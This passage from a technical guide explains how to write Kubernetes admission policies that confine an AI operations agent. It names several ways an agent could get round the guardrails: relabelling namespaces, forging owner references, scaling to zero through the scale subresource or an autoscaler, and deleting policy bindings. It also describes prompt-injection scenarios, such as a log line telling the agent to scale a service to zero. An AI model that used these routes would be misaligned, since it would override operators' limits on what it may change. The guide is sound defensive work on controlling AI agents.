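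Applying the object rule to everyone, including controllers, would make deleting a namespace worse. The namespace controller would delete whatever it could and fail on the protected Deployments. Once a namespace's deletion has started, nobody can cancel it and the API server accepts no new objects there, so the operator could neither repair nor remove the half-empty namespace while the rule was in force.

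A custom resource definition (CRD) adds a new kind of object to the cluster. When someone deletes a CRD, the API server deletes the objects of that kind directly from storage without calling admission, so no policy on those objects can stop it. If the objects describe databases, their controller may then delete the databases too. An admission policy can prevent this only by refusing the deletion of the CRD, which is also cluster-scoped.

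Bulk deletion is the safer case because RBAC treats `deletecollection` as a separate verb from `delete`, and the API server runs the validating policies for each object in turn. `request.name` is empty in bulk requests, so policies should read the object's name from `oldObject.metadata.name`. If a policy refuses a deletion partway through, the objects already deleted are not restored. `kubectl delete deployments --all` sends an ordinary DELETE for each Deployment, with the same result.

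Owner references need more care, because they let an agent delete objects even if it has no delete permission. An owner reference is a field in an object's metadata that names the object it belongs to, as a ReplicaSet names its Deployment. When all of an object's owners are gone, the garbage collector deletes the object. `ops-agent` may update Deployments in `shop`, so it could give `checkout` an owner reference to an object that never existed. The garbage collector would not find that owner, so it would delete `checkout`.

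One more validation in `agent-pod-safety`, which already covers updates to every kind of workload, prevents this:

```yaml
  - expression: >-
      request.operation != 'UPDATE' ||
      (has(object.metadata.ownerReferences) ?
      object.metadata.ownerReferences : []) ==
      (has(oldObject.metadata.ownerReferences) ?
      oldObject.metadata.ownerReferences : [])
    message: "agents may not change owner references"
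```

Kubernetes also has a built-in admission controller, OwnerReferencesPermissionEnforcement, that lets users change these references only on objects they have permission to delete. It is off by default, and on a managed cluster the operator may not be able to turn it on.

### Allowing writes only in labelled namespaces

The protected label is a list of exceptions, and a namespace that nobody labelled is open. The agent-scope label works the other way round. If an administrator forgets it or misspells it, the agent can't write there, and someone will notice. This policy enforces both:

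```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: agent-scope
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: ["*"]
      apiVersions: ["*"]
      operations: ["CREATE", "UPDATE", "DELETE", "CONNECT"]
      resources: ["*/*"]
  matchConditions:
  - name: only-agents
    expression: "'system:serviceaccounts:agents' in request.userInfo.groups"
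  variables:
  - name: labels
    expression: >-
      namespaceObject != null && has(namespaceObject.metadata.labels) ?
      namespaceObject.metadata.labels : {}
  validations:
  - expression: >-
      'example.com/agent-scope' in variables.labels &&
      variables.labels['example.com/agent-scope'] == 'write'
    message: "agents may write only where example.com/agent-scope=write"
  - expression: >-
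      !('example.com/protected' in variables.labels) ||
      variables.labels['example.com/protected'] != 'true'
    message: "agents may not change anything in a protected namespace"
```

`*/*` matches every resource and subresource, so the policy also covers kinds installed later. The policy needs no special case for deletion, because `namespaceObject` depends on the object's namespace, not the operation. If someone mistakenly labels `payments` with `example.com/agent-scope=write`, the second validation still rejects the agent's changes.

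For a cluster-scoped object, `labels` is an empty map and the first validation fails, so the agent can't create namespaces, delete CRDs or add PersistentVolumes, even if RBAC allows it. `agent-protected-namespaces` overlaps with this rule but is worth keeping, because operators tend to relax a broad rule when an agent needs some cluster-scoped object.

An agent's framework may also write to the agent's own namespace, for example to store its state in a ConfigMap. Labelling the `agents` namespace as writable would let the agent change its own deployment if RBAC allowed it, so it is better to exempt only that ConfigMap by name.

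The wildcard doesn't cover every kind, because Kubernetes exempts some from admission policies. For example, no ValidatingAdmissionPolicy can prevent changes to ValidatingAdmissionPolicyBindings. An agent with RBAC permission to delete bindings could therefore delete the one for `agent-scope`, and the policy wouldn't apply to that request. The exemption also ensures that an administrator can always remove a rule that is too broad.

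### Who may change the labels

Many operators would limit the scope policy to Deployments and other workloads. Such a policy doesn't apply to requests that change a Namespace, so an agent that may patch `payments` could get in with two commands:

```bash
kubectl label namespace payments \
  example.com/agent-scope=write example.com/protected-
kubectl set image deployment/ledger -n payments ledger=other-image
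```

The trailing hyphen removes a label. After the first command, the policy treats `payments` like any namespace the agent is allowed to change, so it correctly admits the second command. According to the Kubernetes documentation, new labels may also open network access, because NetworkPolicies (rules about which pods may connect to each other) can select namespaces by label.

For `ops-agent`, the Role withholds `patch` on namespaces, and both `agent-scope` and `agent-protected-namespaces` refuse the first command. But other accounts can relabel `payments` on the agent's behalf. Flux would do it if the agent got a changed Namespace manifest into the Git repository, and the request would carry Flux's name. A rule on the labels should therefore apply to everyone except the people who manage them, here a group called `platform-admins`:

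```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: scope-labels
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: [""]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["CREATE", "UPDATE"]
      resources: ["namespaces", "namespaces/status", "namespaces/finalize"]
  matchConditions:
  - name: not-platform-admins
    expression: "!('platform-admins' in request.userInfo.groups)"
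  variables:
  - name: before
    expression: >-
      oldObject != null && has(oldObject.metadata.labels) ?
      oldObject.metadata.labels : {}
  - name: after
    expression: >-
      has(object.metadata.labels) ? object.metadata.labels : {}
  validations:
  - expression: >-
      ['example.com/agent-scope', 'example.com/protected'].all(k,
      (k in variables.before ? variables.before[k] : '') ==
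      (k in variables.after ? variables.after[k] : ''))
    message: "only platform-admins may change the agent labels"
```

The validation compares each label before and after the request and rejects the request if either has changed. On CREATE the namespace has no earlier version, so it can't start with either label unless an administrator creates it. The list includes the two subresources because writes to them can also change a Namespace's labels.

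Although this rule applies to everyone except a short list of accounts, it is unlikely to break a cluster, because controllers that update a Namespace normally don't change these two labels, so their requests pass. If a tool creates the company's namespaces with the labels already set, the operator has to exempt the tool's account too and protect whatever the tool reads.

If only one namespace is writable, an operator could skip labels and compare `request.namespace` with `shop`. Labels are more useful when teams often add namespaces without involving the policy's author.

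### Labels on individual objects

The same idea can work within a namespace. Suppose `shop` contains some Deployments that people manage by hand, and the agent may change only those labelled `example.com/agent-managed=true`. An update now has two versions of the label, and checking only one of them leaves a gap:

| The policy checks | What the agent can do |
|---|---|
| Only the new version | Add the label to somebody else's Deployment and change its image in the same request |
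| Only the old version | Remove the label from its own Deployment, so that later agent rules no longer recognise it |

Both versions must therefore have the label:

```yaml
  validations:
  - expression: >-
      [object, oldObject].all(o, o == null ||
      (has(o.metadata.labels) &&
      'example.com/agent-managed' in o.metadata.labels &&
      o.metadata.labels['example.com/agent-managed'] == 'true'))
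    message: "agents may change only objects labelled agent-managed=true"
```

The null test lets the same expression work for all three operations. The expression checks only the new version on CREATE and only the old version on DELETE.

This rule can't cover `kubectl scale`. The Scale object that reaches admission has the Deployment's name and namespace but none of its labels, so a policy that matched `deployments/scale` would refuse all scaling, and one that didn't match it would let the agent scale Deployments it isn't otherwise allowed to change. An operator who relies on object labels should remove `deployments/scale` from the agent's Role. The agent can still change the replica count by editing the Deployment, where the policy can read the labels.

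### A published agent policy, line by line

`agent-guardrails`, the sample policy in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, combines a namespace rule, a deletion rule and a replica rule. Podala Narasimha offers it as an illustration, and its parts do the following:

| Part | Effect | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| `failurePolicy: Fail` | Refuses a request if the policy can't be evaluated | |
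| Resource rules | Match Deployments, StatefulSets and the scale of each | Every other workload kind, and Namespaces |
| Match condition | Selects service accounts in `agents` | Agents and tool servers with accounts elsewhere |
| Namespace validation | Refuses writes in `agents` and in namespaces whose names begin with `kube-` | All other namespaces |
| Deletion validation | Refuses DELETE and tells the agent to open a pull request | Deletion through a Namespace or an owner reference |
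| Replica validation | Refuses a Deployment or StatefulSet with zero replicas | A Scale object with zero replicas |
| Binding | Denies violations and records them in the audit log, cluster-wide | |

The omitted workload kinds are DaemonSets, ReplicaSets, ReplicationControllers, Jobs, CronJobs and pods that no controller manages. An agent with a Role that covered them could delete a DaemonSet, which runs one pod on each node and often collects logs or handles networking. The agent could also disable a workload without deleting it. A node selector that matches no node removes all of a DaemonSet's pods, and `suspend: true` stops a CronJob from starting new Jobs.

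The namespace validation blocks changes only in the namespaces it lists, so it leaves `payments` open. It also omits `agentgateway-system`, where the paper's design puts the gateway that checks the agent's tool calls. Podala Narasimha keeps agents out of both by giving them Roles in particular namespaces and never cluster-wide write access. With those Roles in place, the validation adds little unless someone misconfigures RBAC, and then it catches only mistakes that expose a listed namespace, while the agent-scope label covers the rest.

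### Scaling to zero

The replica validation has a more serious flaw. It reads:

```yaml
- expression: >-
    request.operation == 'DELETE' ||
    !has(object.spec.replicas) ||
    object.spec.replicas > 0
```

The `agent-guardrails` policy correctly matches `deployments/scale`, because a rule that lists only `deployments` misses `kubectl scale`. Red Hat's *OPA Gatekeeper is not enforcing deployment replicas using oc or kubectl scale* describes a replica limit that failed to stop `kubectl scale`. Kyverno's sample policy *Restrict Scale* handles creation and scaling in separate rules for this reason. But `agent-guardrails` applies the same test to Deployment and Scale objects, which represent zero replicas differently.

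The API server sets a Deployment's missing replica count to 1 before any policy runs, but leaves an explicit 0 unchanged. `has(object.spec.replicas)` is therefore always true, so the result depends on the last line.

In a Scale object, the count may be absent. Kubernetes' *Scale* marks the observed count in `status` as required but not the desired count in `spec`, and Kubernetes' *generated.proto*, the API definition for v1.33, labels the desired count optional. The reason 0 disappears is in the Go code for the type, where an older release of the package declares the field like this, according to Kubernetes:

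```go
Replicas int32 `json:"replicas,omitempty"`
```

A plain `int32` is 0 if nobody sets it, and `omitempty` drops the field whenever it is 0. The API server therefore omits `spec.replicas` when it is 0 as it converts the Scale object into the form that CEL reads, even if the client explicitly sent 0. `!has(object.spec.replicas)` is then true, and the policy admits the request.

This follows from the type definition and not from a recorded test. An administrator can check it on a cluster without changing anything:

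```bash
kubectl scale deployment checkout -n shop --replicas=0 \
  --dry-run=server \
  --as=system:serviceaccount:agents:ops-agent
```

If the command reports that it scaled the Deployment, the policy has let the request through.

The flaw affects one of the paper's own attack scenarios, in which a log line contains an instruction to scale `checkout` to zero. The design defends against this with a separate component that reads the log, then the gateway, and finally `agent-guardrails`, which is supposed to block the change if the gateway is misconfigured. The policy blocks the change if the tool server edits the Deployment, but not if the server uses the `scale` subresource, which is the natural choice for a tool called `k8s_scale`.

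The fix is to require the field and not excuse its absence:

```yaml
- expression: >-
    request.operation == 'DELETE' ||
    (has(object.spec.replicas) && object.spec.replicas > 0)
```

A Scale object without the field now fails, as it should, and a Deployment always has the field.

The corrected rule still has an inconvenience. If the autoscaler has scaled an idle workload to zero, the agent can't update its image, because the Deployment in the request has zero replicas. For `ops-agent`, it is better to refuse only the change from some replicas to none:

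```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: agent-no-scale-to-zero
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: ["apps"]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["UPDATE"]
      resources:
      - deployments
      - deployments/scale
      - statefulsets
      - statefulsets/scale
  matchConditions:
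  - name: only-agents
    expression: "'system:serviceaccounts:agents' in request.userInfo.groups"
  variables:
  - name: before
    expression: "has(oldObject.spec.replicas) ? oldObject.spec.replicas : 0"
  - name: after
    expression: "has(object.spec.replicas) ? object.spec.replicas : 0"
  validations:
  - expression: "variables.after > 0 || variables.before == 0"
    message: "agents may not scale a workload to zero"
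```

For requests through `scale`, `oldObject` is a Scale object too, so both variables treat a missing count as 0.

The agent can still cut `checkout` from 20 replicas to one, which may be as bad as zero on a busy day. An operator can replace `variables.after > 0` with a minimum such as `variables.after >= 3`. Limiting each change to half the current count, for example, is less useful because the agent can make repeated cuts.

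### Scaling to zero through an autoscaler

`agent-no-scale-to-zero` doesn't apply to the autoscaler's controller, which has its own account. An agent allowed to write HorizontalPodAutoscalers could therefore stop the shop by creating one for `checkout` with `minReplicas: 0` and a metric that reads zero, such as the length of an unused queue.

Because Kubernetes has enabled scaling to zero by default since v1.37, an upgrade can open this route in a cluster whose policies haven't changed. The Role for `ops-agent` doesn't include autoscalers. If the agent ever needs them, it also needs this rule, in a separate policy with the usual match condition:

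```yaml
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: ["autoscaling"]
      apiVersions: ["v2"]
      operations: ["CREATE", "UPDATE"]
      resources: ["horizontalpodautoscalers"]
  validations:
  - expression: "!has(object.spec.minReplicas) || object.spec.minReplicas > 0"
    message: "agents may not let an autoscaler scale to zero"
```

The expression has the same form as the faulty one in `agent-guardrails`, but it is correct here because the Go code declares `minReplicas` as a pointer to an integer. `omitempty` drops a pointer only when it is unset, so a 0 reaches the policy and a missing value means the default of 1. The rule also stops the agent from editing an autoscaler that a person has set to a minimum of 0, where a changed metric could shut the workload down.

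In clusters that run KEDA, an add-on that scales workloads in response to events, an agent can also change replica counts through a ScaledObject, the custom resource that holds KEDA's scaling settings. KEDA uses these settings to manage the HorizontalPodAutoscaler. KEDA's *Admission Webhooks* includes a sample ValidatingAdmissionPolicy that caps `maxReplicaCount` in a ScaledObject at 10, with complementary rules for the built-in kinds. A rule against scaling to zero has to check `minReplicaCount` instead, and must reject a ScaledObject that omits it, because the default is 0. A ScaledObject can also set a separate count for idle periods or use an annotation to hold the workload at a fixed count, and either can be zero. Unless the agent's job is to tune KEDA, it is easier to deny the agent write access to ScaledObjects.

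## Doing the same in Gatekeeper and Kyverno, and choosing an engine

All the agent policies so far run inside the API server, but many clusters already use Gatekeeper or Kyverno for other rules. Some rules about agents also need features that ValidatingAdmissionPolicy (VAP) lacks, such as looking up other objects. The examples here implement rule 5 for namespaces in each engine to show how the engines differ. Under this rule, `ops-agent` and the other agents may not change or delete a namespace labelled `example.com/protected=true`.

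### The rule in Gatekeeper

Gatekeeper splits a rule into two objects. A ConstraintTemplate contains the code and defines a new kind of object. A Constraint is an object of that kind. It selects the resources to check and supplies parameters. For example, in Google Cloud's *Write a custom constraint template*, the template rejects any object with a given name, and the constraint supplies the name.

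```yaml
apiVersion: templates.gatekeeper.sh/v1
kind: ConstraintTemplate
metadata:
  name: agentprotectednamespace
spec:
  crd:
    spec:
      names:
        kind: AgentProtectedNamespace
      validation:
        openAPIV3Schema:
          type: object
          properties:
            group:
              type: string
  targets:
  - target: admission.k8s.gatekeeper.sh
    rego: |
      package agentprotectednamespace

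      violation[{"msg": msg}] {
        input.review.userInfo.groups[_] == input.parameters.group
        labels := input.review.oldObject.metadata.labels
        labels["example.com/protected"] == "true"
        msg := "agents may not change or delete a protected namespace"
      }
```

Gatekeeper passes the admission request to the Rego code as `input.review`, so the requester's groups are in `input.review.userInfo.groups`. `[_]` means "any item in the list". Rego reports a violation only if every line in the braces holds.

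If a field is missing, the line that reads it doesn't hold, so the rule produces no violation and no error. This makes the rule shorter than the CEL version, which needs `has()` before it reads the labels, but it also makes mistakes harder to see. If the author writes `userinfo` instead of `userInfo`, the first line never holds and Gatekeeper lets every agent through. Kubernetes' type checker would catch that mistake in a VAP.

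The constraint puts the code into force:

```yaml
apiVersion: constraints.gatekeeper.sh/v1beta1
kind: AgentProtectedNamespace
metadata:
  name: agents-keep-out
spec:
  enforcementAction: deny
  match:
    kinds:
    - apiGroups: [""]
      kinds: ["Namespace"]
  parameters:
    group: "system:serviceaccounts:agents"
```

A constraint's `match` block can select kinds, namespaces and labels but not users, so the test for agents has to be in the Rego code.

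With both objects in place, Gatekeeper stops an agent from removing the label on `payments` but still lets it delete the namespace. By default, Gatekeeper's webhook receives only CREATE and UPDATE requests. Gatekeeper's *Customizing Admission Behavior* explains how to add DELETE to the webhook configuration. Operators who installed Gatekeeper with Helm can set a value instead:

```bash
helm upgrade gatekeeper gatekeeper/gatekeeper \
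  -n gatekeeper-system --reuse-values \
  --set enableDeleteOperations=true
```

This setting affects every constraint in the cluster. During a deletion, Gatekeeper copies the stored object into `input.review.object`, so rules about an object's contents run on deletions too. For example, VMware describes requiring a team label on every Deployment as a common first policy. Once the webhook receives DELETE requests, that policy also blocks the deletion of old Deployments without the label. It can also block the namespace controller and leave a namespace half deleted. Before changing the setting, the operator should make existing rules ignore deletions by testing `input.review.operation`.

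Gatekeeper's *Admission Review Input* lists `oldObject` as available only on UPDATE, while Open Policy Agent's *Overview & Architecture* lists UPDATE and DELETE. The API server sends it on both. To match the VAP fully, the operator must also add `namespaces/status` and `namespaces/finalize` to the webhook's resources, because the wildcard there leaves out subresources.

Gatekeeper's constraint webhook also fails open by default, so a request goes through if the API server can't reach the webhook. For this reason, an early Gatekeeper README advised against rules that imitate RBAC by checking who made the request. Operators can now run several copies of Gatekeeper and set the webhook to refuse requests when it fails.

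A second Gatekeeper webhook protects the label that exempts a namespace from all constraints. Without it, anyone able to label the `payments` namespace could turn off every Gatekeeper rule there. The webhook fails closed by default, which is acceptable because the API server calls it only for changes to namespaces.

### The rule in Kyverno

Kyverno keeps the scope, the requester test and the check in one policy. Its older type, ClusterPolicy, has `match` and `exclude` blocks that can select users, groups and service accounts as well as resources, according to Kyverno (2023). This fragment selects deletions of namespaces by `ops-agent`:

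```yaml
match:
  any:
  - resources:
      kinds: ["Namespace"]
      operations: ["DELETE"]
    subjects:
    - kind: ServiceAccount
      name: ops-agent
      namespace: agents
```

The check is usually a YAML pattern. In Kyverno's example, a limit on replicas is written as `replicas: '<= 5'` where the field appears in a Deployment. People who don't program can read these patterns easily, but Kyverno is about to remove them along with ClusterPolicy.

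The replacement types use CEL. Kyverno (2026) announced in August, with version 1.19, that they can now do everything the old types could. ValidatingPolicy replaces the `validate` rules in a ClusterPolicy. MutatingPolicy, GeneratingPolicy and ImageValidatingPolicy replace the rules that change objects, create objects and verify images, and DeletingPolicy replaces the separate CleanupPolicy. Kyverno's *Overview* gives this timetable for the old types:

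| Version | Date | Old policy types |
|---|---|---|
| 1.17 | February 2026 | Marked for deprecation |
| 1.18 | April 2026 | Critical fixes only |
| 1.19 | August 2026 | Officially deprecated; last version with full support |
| 1.20 | November 2026 (estimated) | Removed |

The date has already slipped once. When Kyverno announced version 1.17, it expected to remove the old types in October. In early November it was still patching the 1.19 series, where version 1.19.2 fixed a critical privilege-escalation flaw described in OffSeq's *CVE-2026-122313* (2026). An operator should install that fix now and convert the old policies before moving to 1.20, because an agent rule left in a ClusterPolicy would stop working. This command lists the policies to convert:

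```bash
kubectl get clusterpolicies.kyverno.io,policies.kyverno.io -A
```

The conversion can be a sizeable job. Big Bang, a US Department of Defense software platform, had 50 ClusterPolicies to convert, according to its *Add support for new Kyverno policy types*. Kyverno publishes a guide that maps each old field to a new one, and existing tests for its command-line tool work unchanged on the new policies.

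As a ValidatingPolicy, the rule for protected namespaces begins like this:

```yaml
apiVersion: policies.kyverno.io/v1
kind: ValidatingPolicy
metadata:
  name: agent-protected-namespaces
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  validationActions: [Deny]
  evaluation:
    background:
      enabled: false
```

The `matchConstraints`, `matchConditions` and `validations` that follow are the same as in the VAP `agent-protected-namespaces`. The policy has no binding, so it sets the `Deny` action itself. The `evaluation` block turns off scans of stored objects for this rule.

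Kyverno writes its own webhook configuration from the policies in the cluster, so a policy that lists DELETE makes the API server send those deletions to Kyverno. The Kyverno project's own tests of an early 1.10 build, reported in Kyverno's scaling guide, recorded one review for each deletion of a ConfigMap. Webhook configuration has changed since then, so it is worth checking what the API server sends to each engine:

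```bash
kubectl get validatingwebhookconfigurations -o custom-columns=\
'NAME:.metadata.name,OPERATIONS:.webhooks[*].rules[*].operations'
```

### How the three versions differ

| | VAP | Gatekeeper | Kyverno ValidatingPolicy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the check runs | In the API server | Webhook | Webhook |
| Language | CEL | Rego or CEL | CEL |
| Where the scope is set | Policy and binding | Constraint | Policy |
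| Requester's groups | `request.userInfo.groups` | `input.review.userInfo.groups` | `request.userInfo.groups` |
| Receives DELETE | If the policy lists it | Only after a change to the webhook | If the policy lists it |
| Reading a missing field | Error | No violation (in Rego) | Error |
| If the check can't run | Refuses by default | Admits by default | Refuses by default |
| Other objects it can read | Parameters and the namespace | Any kind that it caches | Any kind that it has permission to read |
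| Scans stored objects | No | Yes | Yes |

Rules that depend on namespace labels, like the agent-scope rule, used to be awkward to write in Gatekeeper because the code couldn't read the namespace directly. Since version 3.22, Rego can read it from `input.namespace` and CEL from `namespaceObject`, according to the release notes in Big Bang's *chore(deps): update gatekeeper*.

The engines also save work on pod templates. `agent-pod-safety` needs a variable to find the pod description in each kind of workload. Kyverno can instead derive rules for Deployments and other built-in workloads from a rule on pods. Gatekeeper's expansion feature works out the pod that a Deployment would create and applies the pod rules to it.

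However, expansion may not suit rules about agents. A contributor who wanted to let users edit a Deployment but not its pod template found that expansion passed on only the new object, without the requester or the old version, and proposed a fix in the GitHub pull request *Include oldObject and admission request metadata in expansion*. According to Big Bang's *Update gatekeeper*, version 3.23 still had a related bug to fix, in which an expanded review lost the original operation. An operator who combines expansion with a test for agents should try it with a Deployment sent by an agent.

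### Why scans can't apply rules about the requester

Admission policies check only new requests. Gatekeeper and Kyverno can also scan objects already in the cluster. Kubernetes deliberately omitted this from VAP, and its design document leaves auditing of stored objects to other projects.

Gatekeeper calls the scan an audit. According to the Gatekeeper project, it runs periodically and writes the violations it finds into the status of each constraint. Canonical's Gatekeeper package on Charmhub runs an audit every 60 seconds by default and reports at most 20 violations. The status can therefore be incomplete, but operators can get the total from the metric `gatekeeper_violations`. Kyverno writes its results to PolicyReport objects.

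A scan can't apply the rule for protected namespaces because a stored object doesn't record who created or changed it. Its `managedFields` come closest, but they name the program that set each field, such as `kubectl`, and the client can choose that name. Gatekeeper therefore leaves `userInfo` and `operation` empty during an audit, so the rule's first line is never true and the audit reports no violations, even if an agent has changed the namespace.

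Rules that exempt people have the opposite problem: they can report false violations during an audit. Suppose a Rego rule allows only `platform-admins` to change Deployments in `payments`. In an audit the requester has no groups, so every Deployment there appears to break the rule. The rule needs a check that skips it when `userInfo` is empty.

If Gatekeeper is down when an agent deletes `payments`, no later Gatekeeper audit can report the deletion, because there is nothing left to scan. The API server's separate audit log does record requesters and deletions.

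Scans are useful for rules that apply no matter who created the object. For example, a rule against privileged pod templates in `shop`, without the test for agents, would find the forgotten privileged Deployment at zero replicas. Both `agent-pod-safety` and the Pod Security dry run miss that Deployment.

### A rule that has to look up other objects

Agent Sandbox is a Kubernetes project for running agents in isolated pods. An administrator describes each pod in a custom resource called Sandbox. The project's *Protecting Agentic Sandboxes with OPA Gatekeeper* shows how to stop anyone, including administrators, from giving new permissions to a service account while a sandbox is using it.

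The rule runs when someone creates or updates a RoleBinding or ClusterRoleBinding. For each service account in the binding, the Rego code looks for pods that run under that account in its namespace. If a Sandbox owns one of those pods, Gatekeeper refuses the binding. In the guide's test, giving the account `sandbox-sa` the read-only role `view` should fail. A binding should succeed if the account is unused or only ordinary pods use it.

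The binding doesn't list the pods that use the account, so the rule has to read objects outside the request. Querying the API server each time would be slow, so Gatekeeper keeps copies of selected objects in memory, and Rego reads them through `data.inventory`. The administrator lists the kinds to copy in a `Config` object. If that list leaves out pods, the rule finds none and admits every binding.

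A VAP can't search the cluster like this. It can use pods as parameters, and the API server then evaluates the policy once for each pod that the policy binding selects. But those pods must be in one fixed namespace or in the namespace of the request. This doesn't cover every case because a RoleBinding can name a service account from another namespace, and a ClusterRoleBinding has no namespace.

Judging by how the guide describes the code, an administrator can still get around the rule in several ways:

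- Create the binding before the sandbox starts, when no pod uses the account yet.
- Bind the role to the group `system:serviceaccounts:sandbox-ns`, which includes the account but is not a service account itself.
- Add permissions to a role that the account already has, which needs no new binding.

Gatekeeper's copies can also lag slightly behind the cluster, so a binding created just after the pod might pass. The rule is better at catching mistakes than at stopping someone determined to widen a sandbox's access.

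The example cluster doesn't need a lookup, because all its agents have accounts in one namespace. This VAP lets only `platform-admins` create or edit bindings that name those accounts:

```yaml
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: ["rbac.authorization.k8s.io"]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["CREATE", "UPDATE"]
      resources: ["rolebindings", "clusterrolebindings"]
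  matchConditions:
  - name: not-platform-admins
    expression: "!('platform-admins' in request.userInfo.groups)"
  validations:
  - expression: >-
      !has(object.subjects) || object.subjects.all(s,
      !(s.kind == 'ServiceAccount' &&
      has(s.namespace) && s.namespace == 'agents') &&
      !(s.kind == 'Group' && s.name == 'system:serviceaccounts:agents') &&
      !(s.kind == 'User' && s.name.startsWith('system:serviceaccount:agents:')))
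    message: "only platform-admins may give permissions to agents"
```

It covers accounts that no pod uses yet, and it catches bindings that name the agents' group or give an agent's full username as a user. It doesn't cover changes to a role that an agent already has. It also doesn't cover wider groups such as `system:authenticated`, because Kubernetes maintains its own bindings for those. The lookup is necessary where agents' accounts are spread over many namespaces and only the Sandbox objects identify them.

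Kyverno can do such lookups with the functions `resource.Get` and `resource.List`. Kyverno's *CEL Libraries* uses `resource.List` to list every Ingress (an object that routes web traffic into the cluster) and reject a new one that repeats an existing path. A lookup in either engine can miss a conflict between two requests that arrive at the same time, since neither object has been stored when the engine checks the other.

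### What the checks cost

A webhook should be slower than a VAP, because the API server has to send the request over the network and wait for a response. Gatekeeper's *Integration with Kubernetes Validating Admission Policy* and the GOV.UK infrastructure team's *Use of admission policy* (2026) both list lower latency among the advantages of VAP. Neither gives a measurement, so the size of the difference on any particular cluster is unknown.

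Bugwadia and Emara (2024) profiled Kyverno's older engine in a post on the blog of Nirmata, the company that created Kyverno. They found that checking preconditions and copying JSON took much of the time the engine spent handling requests. The engine converted its stored data to and from JSON for every query, and it built a new interpreter for its query language, JMESPath, for every request.

The newer types don't use JMESPath, so those results don't carry over. CNCF's *Optimizing Kubernetes admission control* (November 2026) reports a profile of the CEL-based engines. The developers had expected CEL evaluation to account for most of the overhead, but the subtitle, "Where Kyverno's CEL admission cost actually goes", implies that it didn't. If so, simplifying the expressions in an agent policy would do little to make Kyverno faster.

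The number of requests that a policy sends to the webhook may matter more. Kubo's *Kyverno vs OPA Gatekeeper* (2026) attributes trouble in a production cluster running K3s, a small version of Kubernetes, to a wildcard policy. Kubo sells a related product, so its account needs checking and shouldn't be treated as a benchmark, but the mechanism is plausible. The `agent-scope` policy, for example, matches `*/*`. As a VAP, it adds only one string comparison to each write from anyone other than an agent. A webhook rule with the same wildcard could send every write in the cluster over the network, including the constant updates from nodes and controllers, unless the webhook configuration filters them out.

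An operator can compare the two methods on a real cluster with the API server's own metrics, which record the time spent on each webhook and each VAP:

```bash
kubectl get --raw /metrics | grep -E \
'webhook_admission_duration|validating_admission_policy_check_duration'
```

The delay is unlikely to slow the agent noticeably, since its language model takes much longer to respond. Controllers are more sensitive to the delay because they send many more requests. Kyverno's scaling guide also warns that several thousand Kyverno policy resources could crash a cluster if the API server doesn't have enough memory.

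### Choosing by need

| Need | Suitable engine |
|---|---|
| No extra service to run | VAP |
| Lookups of other objects, or data from outside the cluster | Gatekeeper or Kyverno |
| Image signatures | Kyverno, or Gatekeeper with an external provider |
| Changes to objects that depend on the requester | MutatingAdmissionPolicy or Kyverno |
| Reports on stored objects | Gatekeeper or Kyverno |
| Exceptions as separate objects | Kyverno |
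| A managed service built on Gatekeeper | Gatekeeper, with VAP for the agent rules |

Verifying image signatures is the strongest reason to add an engine for `ops-agent`. The agent is allowed to change container images in `shop`, so an injected instruction could make it deploy an attacker's image in an otherwise harmless pod. A signature check can require every image to come from the company's own build system. A VAP can compare the image's name with a list of approved registries, but it can't fetch and verify a signature.

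Kyverno does this with ImageValidatingPolicy, which has been stable since version 1.18. Gatekeeper needs a separate program, called a provider, to fetch the data. GitHub's *Enforce admission policies with artifact attestations in Kubernetes using OPA Gatekeeper* (2025) announced a public preview of one that checks signed statements about how GitHub built an image. Kyverno's developers hoped to bring their image functions into VAP, according to Nirmata's *Leveling Up Policy Enforcement in Kubernetes* (2025).

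Mutation matters less for the example cluster, which doesn't stamp workloads with the requester's name. An operator who does want stamping can't use Gatekeeper for it, because Gatekeeper's mutations can't read `userInfo`. GOV.UK's team gives this as one of two reasons for sometimes using Kubernetes' built-in policies. MutatingAdmissionPolicy, VAP's built-in counterpart for changing objects, can read `userInfo` and has been on by default since v1.36.

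A Kyverno PolicyException object can exempt some requests without an edit to the policy, which is convenient but needs care with agents. The example in CNCF's *Announcing Kyverno Release 1.16* (2025) exempts any object named `skipped-deployment`. If that exception applied to a rule about privileged containers, `ops-agent` could run them by creating a Deployment with that name. An exception should therefore also test the requester, and no agent should have permission to write PolicyExceptions. To make an exception to a VAP, the operator has to edit the policy, its binding or its parameters, which is slower but keeps the exceptions in fewer places.

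Several vendors have already chosen Gatekeeper for their customers. Google Cloud's Policy Controller uses Gatekeeper's templates, Alibaba Cloud's *gatekeeper component overview and release history* describes an add-on for its Kubernetes service, and VMware includes Gatekeeper in its service without preset rules. Before relying on such a service to protect `payments`, the operator should check whether it allows changes to the webhook. Red Hat's *Gatekeeper operator overview*, for example, documents a setting that adds DELETE to the operations the webhook checks. If a managed service doesn't allow this, a VAP can still cover deletions.

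### Running VAP and an engine together

GOV.UK's team decided in August 2026 to keep Gatekeeper and Rego wherever possible, mainly so that its engineers have fewer languages to remember. The team uses Kubernetes' built-in policies only when Gatekeeper can't do the job or when speed matters. Preferring Gatekeeper is sensible for general rules, such as required labels, where a later audit can find anything the webhook missed.

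For rules about agents, however, audit can't find what the webhook missed. A VAP is worth the second policy language for the rules that keep `ops-agent` out of `payments`, away from the nodes and unable to scale the shop to zero. These rules don't need lookups, and as a VAP they keep working if the engine is down or someone removes it. Mikhalev (2026) reports in *Completed Is Not Restored* that scaling Kyverno to zero also removes its webhooks, so the API server stops calling Kyverno.

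An engine can also generate VAPs from its own policies, which avoids maintaining two versions by hand. In Gatekeeper, the operator writes the template in CEL and adds the label `gatekeeper.sh/use-vap: "yes"`. Gatekeeper's webhook can then act as a backup if the VAP fails open. Gatekeeper introduced VAP generation as an alpha feature in version 3.16, so the operator should check its status in the installed version. Rules that use lookups or external data have to stay in the webhook.

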